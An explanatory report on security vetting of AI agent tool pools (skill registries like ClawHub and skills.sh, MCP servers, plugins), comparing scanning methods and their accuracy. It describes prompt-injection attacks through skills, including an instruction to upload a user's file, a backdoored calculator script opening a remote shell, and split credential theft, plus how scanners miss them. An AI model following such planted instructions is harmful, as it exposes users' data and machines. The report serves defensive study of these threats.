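# Vetting and security scanning of the software pools from which AI agents draw tools

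## What agents take from shared tool pools, and where a check can be made

An AI agent is a program built around a large language model that carries out tasks as well as answering questions. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt et al., 2026) describes a loop in which the model interprets a request, selects and invokes a capability, and uses the result in its next round of reasoning. An agent with a command shell, a file system and a network connection can do much of what its user could do at the keyboard. Users extend it further by installing software that other people wrote, which they find in tool pools. A tool pool is any shared collection from which agents or their users install tools. Tool pools include skill marketplaces, registries of tool servers, plugin directories, and the package repositories that programmers used long before agents existed. Many of these pools let anyone publish.

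### Four types of listing

The items in a pool are called listings, and agents draw on four types. One type, the skill, is a folder containing a SKILL.md file of written instructions for the agent, often with scripts and data. Skills appeared in October 2025 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. By January 2026, Liu, Chen and colleagues could collect 98,380 skills from two community registries for *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026). Other coding agents, including Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, read the same format.

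An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a common format for such calls. The agent uses each tool's description to decide when to call that tool. Liu and colleagues distinguish MCP servers from skills by where the code runs, which is a separately administered server for MCP and the user's own machine for a skill. Some MCP servers also run locally, but when one runs remotely, vetting is limited because a registry cannot scan files that never leave the publisher's server.

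Anthropic's *Plugins reference* defines a plugin as a self-contained directory of components, such as skills, further agents, MCP servers and hooks (commands that run automatically at set points in a session). Installing one plugin can therefore add several types of listing. It can also add other plugins, because Claude Code installs the dependencies a plugin declares.

Ordinary packages, from npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python, often reach an agent indirectly. A skill may list packages that its scripts need, or its instructions may include an install command that the agent then runs. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* that a developer writes and reviews each call into a package, whereas an agent picks the skill itself and builds the inputs from the user's request and any outside content it is processing.

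### One skill, taken apart

Anthropic explains the format with a skill for handling PDF files. The folder contains SKILL.md, two more text files (a form-filling guide and a technical reference) and a Python script that fills in a form. The agent takes these in at three points.

At the start of a session, an agent loads only the metadata of each installed skill, which is the name and description at the top of its SKILL.md file. Agent Skills' *Specification*, which defines the format, limits the name to 64 characters and the description to 1,024. The agent loads this text even for skills it never uses, so a publisher's words reach the model before any task begins.

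The second moment comes when a task matches the description. If the user asks for a summary of a PDF, the agent reads all of SKILL.md. It opens the guide to forms only if the task involves a form.

Scripts come last. The agent runs them through the command shell and receives only their output. According to Anthropic, the code itself never enters the model's context. This saves context space, but it also means the model normally runs code it has not read, so it cannot apply whatever caution it would apply to suspicious text.

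A skill's script runs with the user's privileges, and how far those extend depends on the product. Skills run through Anthropic's API have no network access, while skills in Claude Code have the same network access as any other program on the computer. Anthropic advises treating a skill "like installing software" and using only skills from trusted sources.

Many skills contain no executable code. Li and colleagues found it in 44.3% of the 48,682 skills on ClawHub, a large public registry, in March 2026. Holzbauer and colleagues found scripts in only 12% to 16% of skills on two other marketplaces and the code-hosting site GitHub.

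### Program and instruction at once

A skill folder that contains only plain text can still do harm. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a skill that summarises spreadsheet data in CSV files. Its last step is an instruction to upload the file to an outside address, supposedly for validation. The skill needs no script for this, because the agent can already send files and the instruction is enough to make it do so.

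Security researchers call this prompt injection. An attacker places text where an agent will read it so that the agent follows the attacker's instructions. The text can be in the listing, as in the CSV skill, or in a web page, document or email that the agent opens later during a legitimate task. The second case is called indirect prompt injection.

Skills are hard to vet because legitimate ones work by the same mechanism as malicious ones. *Building a self-driving skills.sh leaderboard*, by Vercel, the company that runs the skill directory skills.sh, says that "Skills are prompt injections by design". Vercel's automated reviewer therefore does not object to forceful wording or to a skill that reads settings from the user's machine. It checks whether a person could read the skill and understand what it will do. This is a sensible test for concealment, but it is weaker against the CSV skill,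 whose upload step is easy to understand and is wrong only because summarising a file does not require sending it anywhere.

A check that covers only the code or only the text can miss an attack that uses both. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks in which the written instructions have the agent prepare something that a script later uses, so neither part needs to look fully malicious by itself.

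### Registries that host and registries that index

A registry is a pool open to outside publishers. ClawHub, the registry for the open-source agent OpenClaw, hosts the files itself. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) reports that ClawHub had 33,399 listings in March 2026, 65,175 in June and 68,096 in July. Yang and colleagues crawled 85,130 listings for a study dated November.

The larger registries keep only a searchable catalogue, while the files stay in their authors' GitHub repositories. The skills.sh directory listed over 1.3 million skills on 18 October 2026, according to *Skill or Threat?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). SkillsMP, an independent community project, indexes over four million skill files. These totals are a poor measure of how many different skills exist. Developers reuse skills by copying folders between repositories (Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues,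 2026, *GitSkills*). The *GitSkills* collection of 3,797,117 SKILL.md files from 282,200 repositories keeps these duplicates.

Hosting skills gives an operator more control than indexing them. ClawHub can hold back or withdraw a file, and it knows exactly which files it scanned. An index can hide its entry, but the repository remains on GitHub, where its owner can change or delete it without the index operator's approval. Holzbauer and colleagues found 21,800 skills that marketplace indexes still referred to but the repositories no longer contained. Vercel describes skills.sh as "a leaderboard, not a registry". Anyone can publish a skill on GitHub, and it appears on skills.sh once people install it.

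Curated pools, which admit only what their operator has chosen or approved, can use either arrangement. A Claude Code plugin marketplace, for instance, is essentially a catalogue file that lists each plugin and where to fetch it. According to Anthropic's *Create and distribute a plugin marketplace*, that location can be another repository.

### From publication to update

To publish the PDF skill on ClawHub, an author runs a command that uploads the folder with a name and version number. The registry then has the complete files and can scan them before anyone else has a copy. It can also examine the account that submitted them. On skills.sh, there is no submission to inspect. According to Vercel's account of its system, automatic review starts when someone first installs the skill, so the first user installs it before it has been reviewed.

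Approval is the operator's decision about what to do with the findings. The operator can list the skill, attach a warning, hide it from search or refuse it, and can ask a human reviewer before deciding. Practice varies widely. ClawHub shows verdicts from several scanners. It has reason to scan, because the ClawHavoc campaign, uncovered in February 2026, spread hundreds of malicious skills through it. Yang and colleagues found no scanner at SkillsMP, whose FAQ tells users to review the code before installing.

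Installing a skill means copying its folder to a place where the agent looks for skills. This is the last point at which a person can read the files before the agent acts on them, and a company can run its own scanner here. For plugins, Claude Code opens a pane that can list the skills, hooks and servers to be installed, although Anthropic notes that for a local or custom marketplace the pane may show only that components "will be discovered at installation". The user can also pin the skill to the exact version of the files that was reviewed.

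During use, the software that runs the agent can ask the user to confirm a command, restrict which files and network addresses the agent can reach, and keep a log. Some material becomes visible only at this stage. For example, a skill may fetch a web page each time it runs, and an earlier scan of the skill's folder doesn't cover what that page will contain. Registries and researchers can test for such behavior in advance with a sandbox run, which means running the listing in an isolated environment and monitoring what it does.

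When a skill's author releases version 1.1, the verdict on version 1.0 doesn't cover the new files. Users may receive those files without choosing the version. According to the instructions listed on skills.sh, the update command in ClawHub's command-line tool fetches the latest version unless the user names another. Claude Code updates plugins automatically by default from most of Anthropic's official marketplaces and from those that a user adds through a claude.ai account, but not from the rest, including community and third-party marketplaces. The registry can scan again whenever the contents change. Vercel does this, and detects changes by comparing a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the files, with the one it recorded at the last review. A user who has pinned the skill keeps version 1.0, along with any faults that version 1.1 was meant to fix.

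### Malicious, vulnerable and high-capability

Scanners raise alarms about three different properties, and much of the confusion over how dangerous these pools are comes from adding them together.

A malicious listing is one its author built to do harm. For example, Liu and colleagues found a skill named math-calculator that was presented as a calculator, but its script connected to an attacker's server and gave the attacker control of the user's command line.

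A vulnerable listing contains a mistake that others can exploit, though its author meant no harm. Li and colleagues describe a travel skill whose instructions have the agent fill in a city name from the content it is reading. If the skill's script passes that text unchecked to a function that executes commands, whoever wrote the content can run commands on the user's machine. Detecting such mistakes requires different methods from detecting malware, because the code contains no evidence of bad intent.

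A high-capability listing is one that can do a great deal, whatever the intent behind it. The voice-message skill that Gao and colleagues examined generates audio and delivers it through a workplace messaging service, so it runs a script, uses the network and handles an access token, all for its stated purpose. One of the four scanners whose reports they compared still rated its handling of the token a high-severity risk, which is a claim about vulnerability. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) points out that installing a skill adds no privilege that the session lacked, but lets the skill direct privileges that the agent already holds.

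Sensitive capability can justify a closer look, but it is a poor basis for a verdict. Under Xiong and Zhang's rules for human reviewers, it does not justify a flag on its own. Intent is harder to determine. Yang and colleagues sort skills by both intent and harm, using "suspicious" when nobody can reliably determine the intent and "risky" for legitimate skills that could still cause damage. When they applied this scheme to the 157 skills that Liu and colleagues had confirmed as malicious, they agreed that 95 were malicious, but reclassified 34 as benign and 28 as risky or suspicious. Both teams examined the skills by hand, so a disagreement this large is a reason to be wary of treating any count of malicious listings as fact.

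### Three measures of a check

Recall is the share of malicious listings that a check flags. The false positive rate is the share of benign listings that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged listings that really are malicious. Take an invented registry of 1,000 listings, 20 of them malicious, and a scanner that produces these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 18 | 2 | 20 |
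| Benign | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 116 | 884 | 1,000 |

Recall is 90% (18 of 20 malicious listings), and the false positive rate is 10% (98 of 980 harmless ones). But precision is only about 16% (18 of 116 flagged listings), so a moderator reviewing the flagged listings will find about five harmless ones for every malicious one.

The registry's operator would see only the bottom row of this table. To fill in the rest, someone has to establish which listings are malicious by means other than the scanner, and recall is the harder figure to obtain because it depends on the two listings that nobody flagged. Researchers usually get round this by testing scanners on collections whose labels they already have, often with far more malicious samples than a registry would contain. That changes precision even when the scanner stays the same. If *r* is recall, *f* the false positive rate and *p* the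 share of listings that are malicious, then

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

When *r* is 90% and *f* is 10%, a scanner has a precision of 90% on a test collection that is half malicious. Its precision drops to 16% in the invented registry, where *p* is 2%, and would be below 1% if only one listing in 1,000 were malicious.

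## How scanners examine a listing

A scanner may compare a file with known malware, search for patterns, follow data through the code, have a language model read the listing, or run the listing and record what happens. Many scanners combine several of these methods because each misses different things.

The fake calculator that Liu and colleagues found is a useful test case for scanners. In simplified form, its SKILL.md offers arithmetic and has the agent run a script. The script connects to a remote server and runs whatever the server sends on the computer's command line. The written instructions look ordinary, and the script itself reads no password or key.

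### File hashes and antivirus reputation

The least demanding check computes a file's hash and looks it up in a database of files that others have already judged. VirusTotal, which pools verdicts from many antivirus engines, offers such a lookup, and ClawHub uses it. Cisco AI Defense's open-source scanner, skill-scanner, can optionally run the same lookup on binary files and can also upload a file for analysis. A file is flagged if it matches known malware.

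Exact copies of malicious skills are common enough to make hash lookups worthwhile. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MALSKILLS*, recovered 597 publicly reported malicious skills from ClawHub's archive and found 100 distinct ones after removing duplicates by hash. Once an operator had identified one copy of a skill, a lookup could have caught the others.

Changing one byte of a file changes its hash completely, so a hash lookup finds no match for a new or slightly edited file. Signatures can still match an edited file because they cover characteristic fragments instead of the whole file. Neither method is much use against a harmful plain-English instruction that nobody has reported before. Both checks can flag the calculator script only if someone has already reported it or a similar one, so a lookup that returns nothing is not evidence that the script is safe.

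### Pattern rules over code and text

Each rule in a scanner describes a suspicious pattern and gives it a severity. For the simplest rules, the scanner searches every readable file for particular phrases, such as one telling the agent to ignore its earlier instructions. For others, it parses the code into a syntax tree, a structured representation of the program, and looks for specific operations such as executing a command. The scanner records each match as a finding and bases its verdict on the number and severity of the findings.

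Rules are fast. Yang and colleagues measured 0.05 seconds per skill for ClawHub's own rule engine and one second for the rules in NVIDIA's SkillSpector. Rules also give the same answer every time, and a reviewer can see which line triggered a finding.

Rules for ordinary code do not cover written instructions. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) tested the established code scanners Bandit, Semgrep and Snyk Code on 100 skills, and none detected any prompt-injection patterns. Even with rules written for skills, detection depends on how the attacker expresses the attack. Yang and colleagues examined 1,935 misses by four rule-only scanners and attributed 83% of them either to rules that did not cover the malicious behaviour or to skills that requested it in ordinary language instead of commands.

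Adding rules or raising their severity increases false alarms, because rules don't account for what a listing is for. In the same study, one scanner's rule for undeclared network access matched 48.3% of the malicious skills and 29.3% of the benign ones. Rules should match both the network connection and the command execution in the calculator, but they would also match those operations in a legitimate tool for managing servers.

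### Following data through the code

Data-flow analysis, also called taint tracking, checks whether data passes from one suspicious operation to another. The analyser marks some operations as sources, such as reading a password file or receiving a network message, and others as sinks, such as sending a request or executing a command. It then follows values through variables and function calls, and flags any path from a source to a sink. It would flag a script that puts an access token into an outgoing request, but not one that reads the token and separately downloads a weather report.

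SkillSpector has five rules of this kind. It rates flows from credentials to the network, and from outside input to command execution, as critical. The credential rule would not fire on the calculator, whose script reads no secrets. The other rule should, because the script receives commands over the network and passes them straight to the command line. That rule would detect the connection that makes the attack work, whereas the pattern rules only detected its separate parts.

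Even a real path from sensitive data to an outside server can be harmless. Yang and colleagues describe a scanner that blocked a phone-calling skill for sending its key to the service that had issued it. Such services use the key to recognise their customers.

This analysis takes more work than pattern matching because it needs a separate parser for each programming language. Cisco's skill-scanner, whose rules include some data-flow checks, took four seconds per skill. The analyser cannot follow every value, for instance through code in an unsupported language. It also cannot trace data that the agent itself moves. In the CSV skill described earlier, the agent reads the file and uploads it, so there is no code path to trace.

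### A language model as reader

A language model can read a skill's instructions and scripts together. The scanner gives it the files and a description of the threats to look for, and the model returns findings, each with a severity and an explanation. NVIDIA's *Scan Agent Skills Before Installation* describes this stage as comparing what a skill claims to do with what its code appears to do. A calculator skill that takes commands from an unknown server should fail this comparison, because arithmetic doesn't require them.

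Scanners organise the reading differently. Cisco's skill-scanner puts the skill's contents into a single prompt. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard uses an agent that explores the files, audits the code and then reviews its own findings. Yang and colleagues ran each with three models and recorded the average cost per skill:

| Scanner | Seconds | Tokens (thousands) | Cost at API prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| skill-scanner with a model | 22–69 | 8–11 | $0.0004–$0.03 |
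| SkillSpector with a model | 21–160 | 49–73 | $0.003–$0.16 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 110–271 | 170–306 | $0.005–$0.55 |

At these rates, one pass of SkillSpector over the 85,130 ClawHub skills that Yang and colleagues crawled would cost about $270 with the cheapest model and $13,800 with the most expensive. An operator that rescans every update would also pay for each rescan.

Models can also miss a harmful payload because they don't receive all of the content or because they dismiss what they find. Skill-scanner leaves out content that exceeds its size limit, and in 39 of the 66 cases where neither its rules nor its model detected the payload, the model had never received the instructions. AI-Infra-Guard missed malicious skills 412 times. In 324 of those cases, it had identified the payload but dismissed the finding, often as outside its scope or because the folder contained no code that carried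 out the harmful step. A listing can also contain prompt injections aimed at the scanner's model, which is vulnerable because it reads untrusted text.

A scanner's accuracy also depends on the wording of its question. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026) looked for instructions that loosen a user's control over an agent. The model behind two scanners scored nearly twice as high on a combined measure of precision and recall when the researchers asked it directly about such instructions instead of asking whether the skill was malicious.

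A scanner's verdict on the same skill can also change between runs. Yang and colleagues ran SkillSpector three times with the same model on 129 skills from public registries, and the verdict changed for 57.4% of them. An author who resubmits an unchanged skill may therefore get a different verdict. SkillSpector's overall accuracy varied far less between runs, so an average over many skills can hide this instability.

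### SkillSpector, rules combined with a model

NVIDIA's SkillSpector is open source. ClawHub runs it on submitted skills, and NVIDIA runs it on its own skills before publishing them. The SkillSpector README originally listed 64 patterns and by July 2026 listed 68, including new ones for text that tells an agent never to refuse.

The first stage searches the text, parses the code, traces data flows and applies malware signatures, all without using a model. It also checks the packages a skill declares against OSV.dev, a public database of known vulnerabilities. The scanner then assigns 50 points for each critical finding, 25 for high, 10 for medium and 5 for low. It multiplies the total by 1.3 if the skill contains executable scripts, and a score above 50 produces the recommendation "do not install".

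This sum combines the three properties that the previous section separated. Under the published formula, the critical data-flow finding in the backdoored calculator alone gives 50 × 1.3 = 65. A harmless skill whose script calls an outside program and depends on a package with a known flaw also scores 65, from two high-severity findings. The second skill needs only an update but gets the same recommendation as the backdoor, so anyone using the score has to read the findings behind it.

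The second stage is meant to resolve such cases. According to Yang and colleagues, three model-based analysers inspect each file for threats that need interpretation, including a mismatch between declared and actual behaviour. A further pass checks every finding from the rules and the model against the file and keeps those it confirms with a confidence of at least 0.6. The scanner computes the score from the remaining findings.

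The model can therefore overrule the rules. NVIDIA reports precision of about 87% after this stage but does not give the share of malicious skills in the test, so the figure is a poor guide to precision in a registry. Yang and colleagues studied 454 misses with the model switched on. In 109, the rules alone would have blocked the skill, but it passed after the model's review. Another 134 got past both stages because no rule matched and the model is instructed not to report the kinds of pattern assigned to the rules.

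NVIDIA also says the scanner may miss patterns in languages other than English, cannot read text in images or analyse compiled or encrypted files, and never runs the skill. The model stage is on by default and sends file contents to the model's provider. A company with confidential skills may prefer to turn that stage off and accept a weaker check, or run a model locally.

### Sandbox runs and decoys

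Scanners can monitor a sandbox run at two levels to see what a listing does. A log of tool calls records what the agent asked to do. A system-call trace records the requests that programs make to the operating system, such as opening a file, starting another program or connecting to an address. For the calculator, the log might show only that the agent ran a script, while the trace would show the script connecting to an outside server and starting a command shell.

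Testers often add decoys, such as fake credentials that no legitimate task needs, so that any access to them stands out. The calculator's script would not access them. An attacker might look for them after the connection opened, but only if the attacker was using the connection during the test.

*SkillSentry* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of the same name that uses decoys in a controlled experiment. The system first infers what the advertised task requires, then searches the skill's files for behaviour that may go further and designs a test for each suspicion. Each test runs the same task four times, with and without the skill in both an ordinary environment and one that also contains a decoy. Comparing the runs rules out anything the agent would have done without the skill. SkillSentry classifies a skill as unsafe only when an effect occurred, the skill's files explain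 it, and the advertised task did not need it.

In one case from the SkillSentry paper, a model-based reviewer accepted a skill because its documentation described a safeguard. When SkillSentry ran the skill, the skill deleted a directory and its contents without asking the user.

Requiring a completed effect reduces false alarms, but it can miss harmful actions that fail during the test. If the calculator's server were offline, a system-call trace would still record the attempted connection, but SkillSentry would not count the failed attempt as a violation. Any sandbox can also miss behaviour that the test never triggers. SkillSentry reports such a test as unresolved rather than passed. Some malware detects that it is in a test environment and does nothing harmful there, and Wang and colleagues warn that some can escape and damage the analyst's machine.

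Running an agent four times for each suspicion is impractical across a large registry, so researchers usually shorten the list first. *SkillSecurer* (2026) reports that Liu and colleagues narrowed 98,380 skills to 4,287 candidates. It also describes SkillSieve, a scanner that sends a skill to a language model only if lightweight static checks flag it, and then sends high-risk cases to a panel of three models. However, a skill that the first filter misses never reaches the better checks. MalSkills instead saves model time by having a model reason over a compact map of the skill, and Locate-and-Judge does so by having one read only a few passages.

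### MalSkills, a map of connections across files

Wang and colleagues designed MalSkills to detect attacks that are not apparent from any single file. Their example is a troubleshooting skill with instructions for the agent to prepare a diagnostic bundle, a configuration file that adds the user's cloud credentials to the bundle, and a script that uploads it. Each step could belong to a real support tool, so the theft becomes visible only when someone connects the steps.

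The system first uses 2,665 rules covering ten programming languages to list security-sensitive operations, such as reading a file, contacting a network address or executing a command. A language model then adds operations that the rules do not recognise, including those requested in prose. It is prompted to extract evidence with line numbers and give no verdict, which makes a persuasive description less likely to influence it. When the model keeps finding the same unfamiliar pattern, the system turns the pattern into a new rule and tests the rule before using it.

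Next, MalSkills links the operations in a graph that records which file contains each one, what it acts on, and where values travel between operations. A program-analysis engine traces the values it can follow. The model fills gaps, for instance by recognising that a variable called "token", a phrase about an "API key" and a credentials field in a configuration file all refer to the same kind of secret.

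Finally, the system compares the graph with known malicious patterns, such as information theft or remote control, and gives the model a summary of the relevant part. For the calculator, the graph should link the incoming network message to the command execution, and the model would then have to judge whether a calculator has a reason to do that. The engine traces values only in Python, JavaScript, Java and Go, so for a script in another language the model would have to infer the link.

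Wang and colleagues removed one component at a time and tested the system on 100 malicious and 100 benign skills. Without the rules that extract operations, recall fell from 92% to 27%. Without the model's final reasoning, the false positive rate rose from 5% to 49%. The system therefore relied mostly on rules to detect malicious skills and on the model to filter out false positives. Removing the model from the extraction step lowered recall by only one percentage point, and removing the pattern matching from the final step changed nothing. But the malicious skills came from publicly reported attacks, which tend to be explicit and easy for rules to catch, so the test shows little about how much the model would help against subtler attacks.

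The team then used MalSkills to scan 150,108 distinct skills from seven registries, and it flagged 620. Two members independently reviewed each flagged skill, and a third settled disagreements. They confirmed 400 as malicious, including 230 on ClawHub, though the platforms had not yet confirmed these findings when the paper appeared. Many of the other 220 were benign skills with risky-looking steps, such as installing software from the internet.

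Precision was thus about 65%, against 95% on the test collection. A fall is expected when malicious skills are rare, and a false positive rate of 5% would have made it much larger, with roughly 7,500 false alarms in a corpus of this size instead of 220. The benign test skills were popular ones, which may do more sensitive things than the average listing and so trigger more false alarms. If the false positive rate carries over this poorly from the test to real registries, there is little reason to assume that the 92% recall carries over any better. Nobody reviewed the skills that MalSkills did not flag, so the number of malicious skills it missed is unknown.

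### Locate-and-Judge, reading only the passages that matter

Locate-and-Judge relies on a hypothesis about attention, the numerical weights that determine how much each part of a text influences a language model's computation. In *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026) argue that an injected instruction must receive attention for the model to follow it. A small, inexpensive model can therefore find candidate passages for a stronger one to judge.

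A parser first splits the skill into passages, or spans, along its natural structure of headings, paragraphs, list items and code blocks. A reader model with half a billion parameters then processes the whole text. Its prompt asks it to understand the operational instructions and tells it not to judge whether the skill is malicious. The system reads out the attention weights and gives each span *s* the score

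score(*s*) = Σ *A*(*i*), summed over the tokens *i* in *s*,

where *A*(*i*) is the average attention that token *i* receives from the closing part of the prompt across the model's last four layers. The system keeps the five highest-scoring spans. A larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reads each of them with some surrounding text and estimates the probability that it contains a malicious instruction. If the highest of the five estimates exceeds a preset threshold, the system flags the skill.

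Attention is weak evidence of harm because a skill consists largely of instructions, and legitimate instructions attract attention too. In a test on 21 skills with planted attacks, the planted span ranked first in only 19% of them, but it was among the top five in 86%, which is what the method needs. At a threshold strict enough to produce no false alarms, the judge caught 11 of the 21 attacks when it read only the top-ranked spans and 10 when it read every span. The sample is too small for a difference of one to be meaningful, but the result suggests that skipping most of the text did little to reduce detection.

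The underlying argument has a gap. The hypothesis concerns the small model that reads the skill, not the agent that will later use it. An instruction that the small model gives little weight might still influence a far more capable agent.

For the scan of real registries, Etteib and colleagues collected 134,934 skills from LobeHub, ClawHub and skills.sh. The judge received an average of 660 tokens per skill. The scan cost about $34, while giving the same judge the full text of every skill cost about $76. The saving grows with the length of the skills, since the judge receives at most five spans from each.

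Two of the researchers reviewed 359 flagged skills in full. They agreed that 131 were malicious, 80 were security-testing tools that did not attack their user, and 27 were false alarms. They could not agree on the remaining 121. The reported precision of 83% counts only the 131 malicious skills and the 27 false alarms. The confirmed malicious skills make up 36% of all those reviewed. The true figure depends on how many of the disputed skills are malicious.

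Of the 131 malicious skills, 82 hid their purpose behind a useful-looking function, such as a credential backup that uploaded private keys. Locate-and-Judge flagged 68 of these hidden skills, and the judge reading in full flagged 37, including the 14 that Locate-and-Judge missed. Etteib and colleagues attribute Locate-and-Judge's advantage to dilution: a harmful passage is harder to recognise among pages of harmless text than in isolation. The 82 include only skills that at least one method flagged, so Locate-and-Judge's true recall is probably lower than 68 out of 82.

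Locate-and-Judge missed some malicious skills that the full reading caught, usually because its parser failed to separate a short harmful command from the surrounding text. The researchers propose a second, full reading to catch such cases. The method also examines each skill alone, so it can miss an attack that begins when one harmless-looking skill installs another. It focuses on instructions and largely leaves malicious scripts to other tools. The calculator would probably pass, because its only instructions are to run a script that does arithmetic.

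## What open registries check, and how far their scanners agree

An open registry has to choose among these methods, run them on every upload, and decide how each result affects the listing and its publisher. ClawHub has documented its choices in detail and changed them several times during 2026. It has also released the results of three scanners on 67,453 skills, so outsiders can measure how often the scanners agree.

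### VirusTotal as gatekeeper, February 2026

The Hacker News reported that ClawHub began sending skills to VirusTotal in February 2026, soon after the ClawHavoc campaign came to light. According to OpenClaw, the project that runs ClawHub, the registry packed each new version into a ZIP archive with a small file containing the publisher's details and the version history. It then looked up the archive's hash in VirusTotal's database and, if VirusTotal had no analysis on record, uploaded the archive for a fresh scan. That scan included Code Insight, a service in which a Gemini model reads the skill and its scripts and summarises what they do.

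The archive contained the publisher's details, so the same skill uploaded from a second account would have had a different hash. The lookup could save ClawHub from analysing the same archive twice, but it could not detect a copied skill. For that, ClawHub had to rely on the antivirus engines, which examine the files inside an archive.

ClawHub then used Code Insight's verdict to approve benign skills automatically, put warnings on suspicious ones while leaving them available, and block downloads of malicious ones. It also rescanned every active skill daily. A rescan can change the verdict on unchanged files because antivirus makers keep learning about new malware.

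OpenClaw warned at the time that these scans would not catch everything. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, later found five malicious skills that the registry had left unblocked between February and May.

ClawHub already had its own reviewer in addition to VirusTotal, and the two could disagree. In March, its page for *Openclaw Signet*, a skill that checks whether other skills' files have changed, showed a "suspicious" verdict from VirusTotal and a high-confidence "benign" verdict from OpenClaw. The page displayed a warning despite the benign verdict.

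### A language model takes over the verdict

By May, ClawHub had reversed that order. According to a copy of its *Security + Moderation* documentation from that month, Code Insight's verdicts had become advisory and could no longer hide a skill on their own. New uploads stayed pending until a language model reviewed them.

Static rules could still block a skill immediately, but only when it matched a malicious signature. ClawHub then hid all of the publisher's skills, and any later uploads started out hidden too. Weaker matches went to moderators as evidence and had no automatic effect. The harshest penalty therefore followed from one of the simplest checks. This is defensible if the signatures are narrow enough, but one false match could hide a publisher's whole catalogue, and the documentation uses a false positive as its example of lifting such a hold.

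The process included SkillSpector soon afterwards. OpenClaw described the new arrangement, called ClawScan, in which a Codex agent from OpenAI receives the output of the static rules, VirusTotal and SkillSpector, along with the skill's origin, metadata and moderation history. The agent returns a verdict of clean, suspicious or malicious. SkillSpector's findings appear on the skill's page as advice and cannot block the skill by themselves. ClawScan also writes a Skill Card, which summarizes who published the skill, what it can do and what the scan found.

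The agent mainly judges whether a skill's powers are disclosed and fit its stated purpose. A publisher can add a note explaining unusual behaviour, such as a need for network access. This should spare honest publishers some false alarms, but a dishonest publisher could use the note to try to mislead the model. ClawHub's *AIG Scanner* audit page states that ClawScan does not execute the skill, so it can only judge behaviour that is apparent from the files.

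### What had changed by November

VirusTotal's role continued to shrink. In June, ClawHub's *Security Audits* page still listed it as one of three parts of an audit, but only as supporting "telemetry". In July, the README for OpenClaw's *ClawScan* (2026), an open-source release of the system, described one configuration as matching production. That configuration used SkillSpector and the static rules as scanners and GPT-5.5 as the judge, and did not include VirusTotal.

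The registry next added Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard (A.I.G). By 25 November, OpenClaw's *Security Audits* page listed SkillSpector, A.I.G and ClawScan's own risk analysis as the parts of an audit, and no longer listed VirusTotal. OpenClaw gave no reason and may still use VirusTotal internally. If it does not, the registry has dropped the scanner that flagged most of the skills it judged malicious in May.

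The current version of A.I.G, the scanner ClawHub added, cannot inspect compiled Python files, so ClawHub rejects any skill that contains them until Tencent supplies a fix. Some harmless skills will be rejected, but rejecting them is safer than giving a verdict on files that one of the scanners could not read.

OpenClaw tests proposed changes to ClawScan on part of SkillTrustBench, a collection of labelled skills from Tencent Zhuque Lab (2026). The same lab makes A.I.G, a scanner that reports findings in the benchmark's categories. A good score on the benchmark is therefore weaker evidence for A.I.G than for a scanner from another company.

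The public audit labels have also changed. They are now Pass, Review, Warn and Malicious, and only Malicious comes with advice not to install the skill. A separate risk level of low, medium or high describes how much power the skill has when used as intended. A skill that publishes posts to a user's account might get Review with medium risk even if nothing suggests bad intent. Having two ratings separates high capability from malice, which a single score like SkillSpector's does not.

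An audit can also remain pending or end in an error. OpenClaw's documentation describes tests for investigating scans that time out. One of the test skills is a single file of less than 8 kilobytes, so size alone does not explain the failures.

OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* rules let signed-in users report a listing and let staff hide it or suspend its publisher. A daily check also looks for signs of abuse by publishers, and a publisher who still exceeds the threshold after a warning can automatically lose the account. The owner of a blocked version can download the scan results, fix the skill and upload it under a new version number. Honest publishers need those results, but they also show attackers what the scanners detected.

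In May, OpenClaw's *Security + Moderation* page also offered owners a rescan if they thought a flag was wrong. Since SkillSpector's verdicts often change between runs on the same files, a better result from a rescan may be partly due to chance.

Signing has made less progress. In May, ClawHub proposed signing each approved skill as the final step of its plan, but the November audit page does not include that step. NVIDIA already signs every file in its own catalogue of skills. GitLab's April advisory *GHSA-3vvq-q2qc-7rmp* (2026) shows that OpenClaw could install plugins from ClawHub without enforcing a check that the archive was intact. A good verdict therefore did not guarantee that the user received the files ClawHub had scanned.

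### skills.sh, Smithery and the official MCP Registry

Vercel leaves much of the scanning for skills.sh to outside companies. Vercel's *Automated security audits now available for skills.sh* names three, Gen, Socket and Snyk, and says they had over 60,000 skills to audit at launch. Snyk (2026) announced the arrangement on 17 February, as did Corrons (2026), who works for Gen, in *The trust layer for the agentic era*. The security company SkillSafe later found two more auditors, Runlayer and ZeroLeaks, in the skills.sh API.

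Each company's result appears separately on the skill's page, and the installer shows the results before it copies any files. If a skill is flagged as malicious, skills.sh removes it from the leaderboard and search, but anyone with a direct link can still reach it after a warning. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) reports that AIR Security found a malicious skill listed there in November with a pass from all three auditors.

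The auditors do not apply a common standard. They differed, for example, over edgeone-clawscan, a Tencent skill that checks the security of an OpenClaw installation. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *edgeone-clawscan* (2026) audit rated it safe, noting that it runs commands and sends system information to Tencent but discloses this. ClawHub's *EdgeOne ClawScan* page called it mostly transparent but warned that it asks to store a lasting memory that would affect future skill installations in every project. Mondoo, another scanning company, classed it as prompt injection, objecting to an advertisement built into its reports and to trigger words so broad that the skill could start during unrelated conversations. The three may have examined different versions, but their objections concern what a skill should be allowed to do, which better detection would not settle.

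Registries of MCP servers check different things. Smithery, one such registry, has used MCP-Scan, which searches the descriptions a server gives the agent for hidden instructions. A clean result covers those descriptions but not the server's code.

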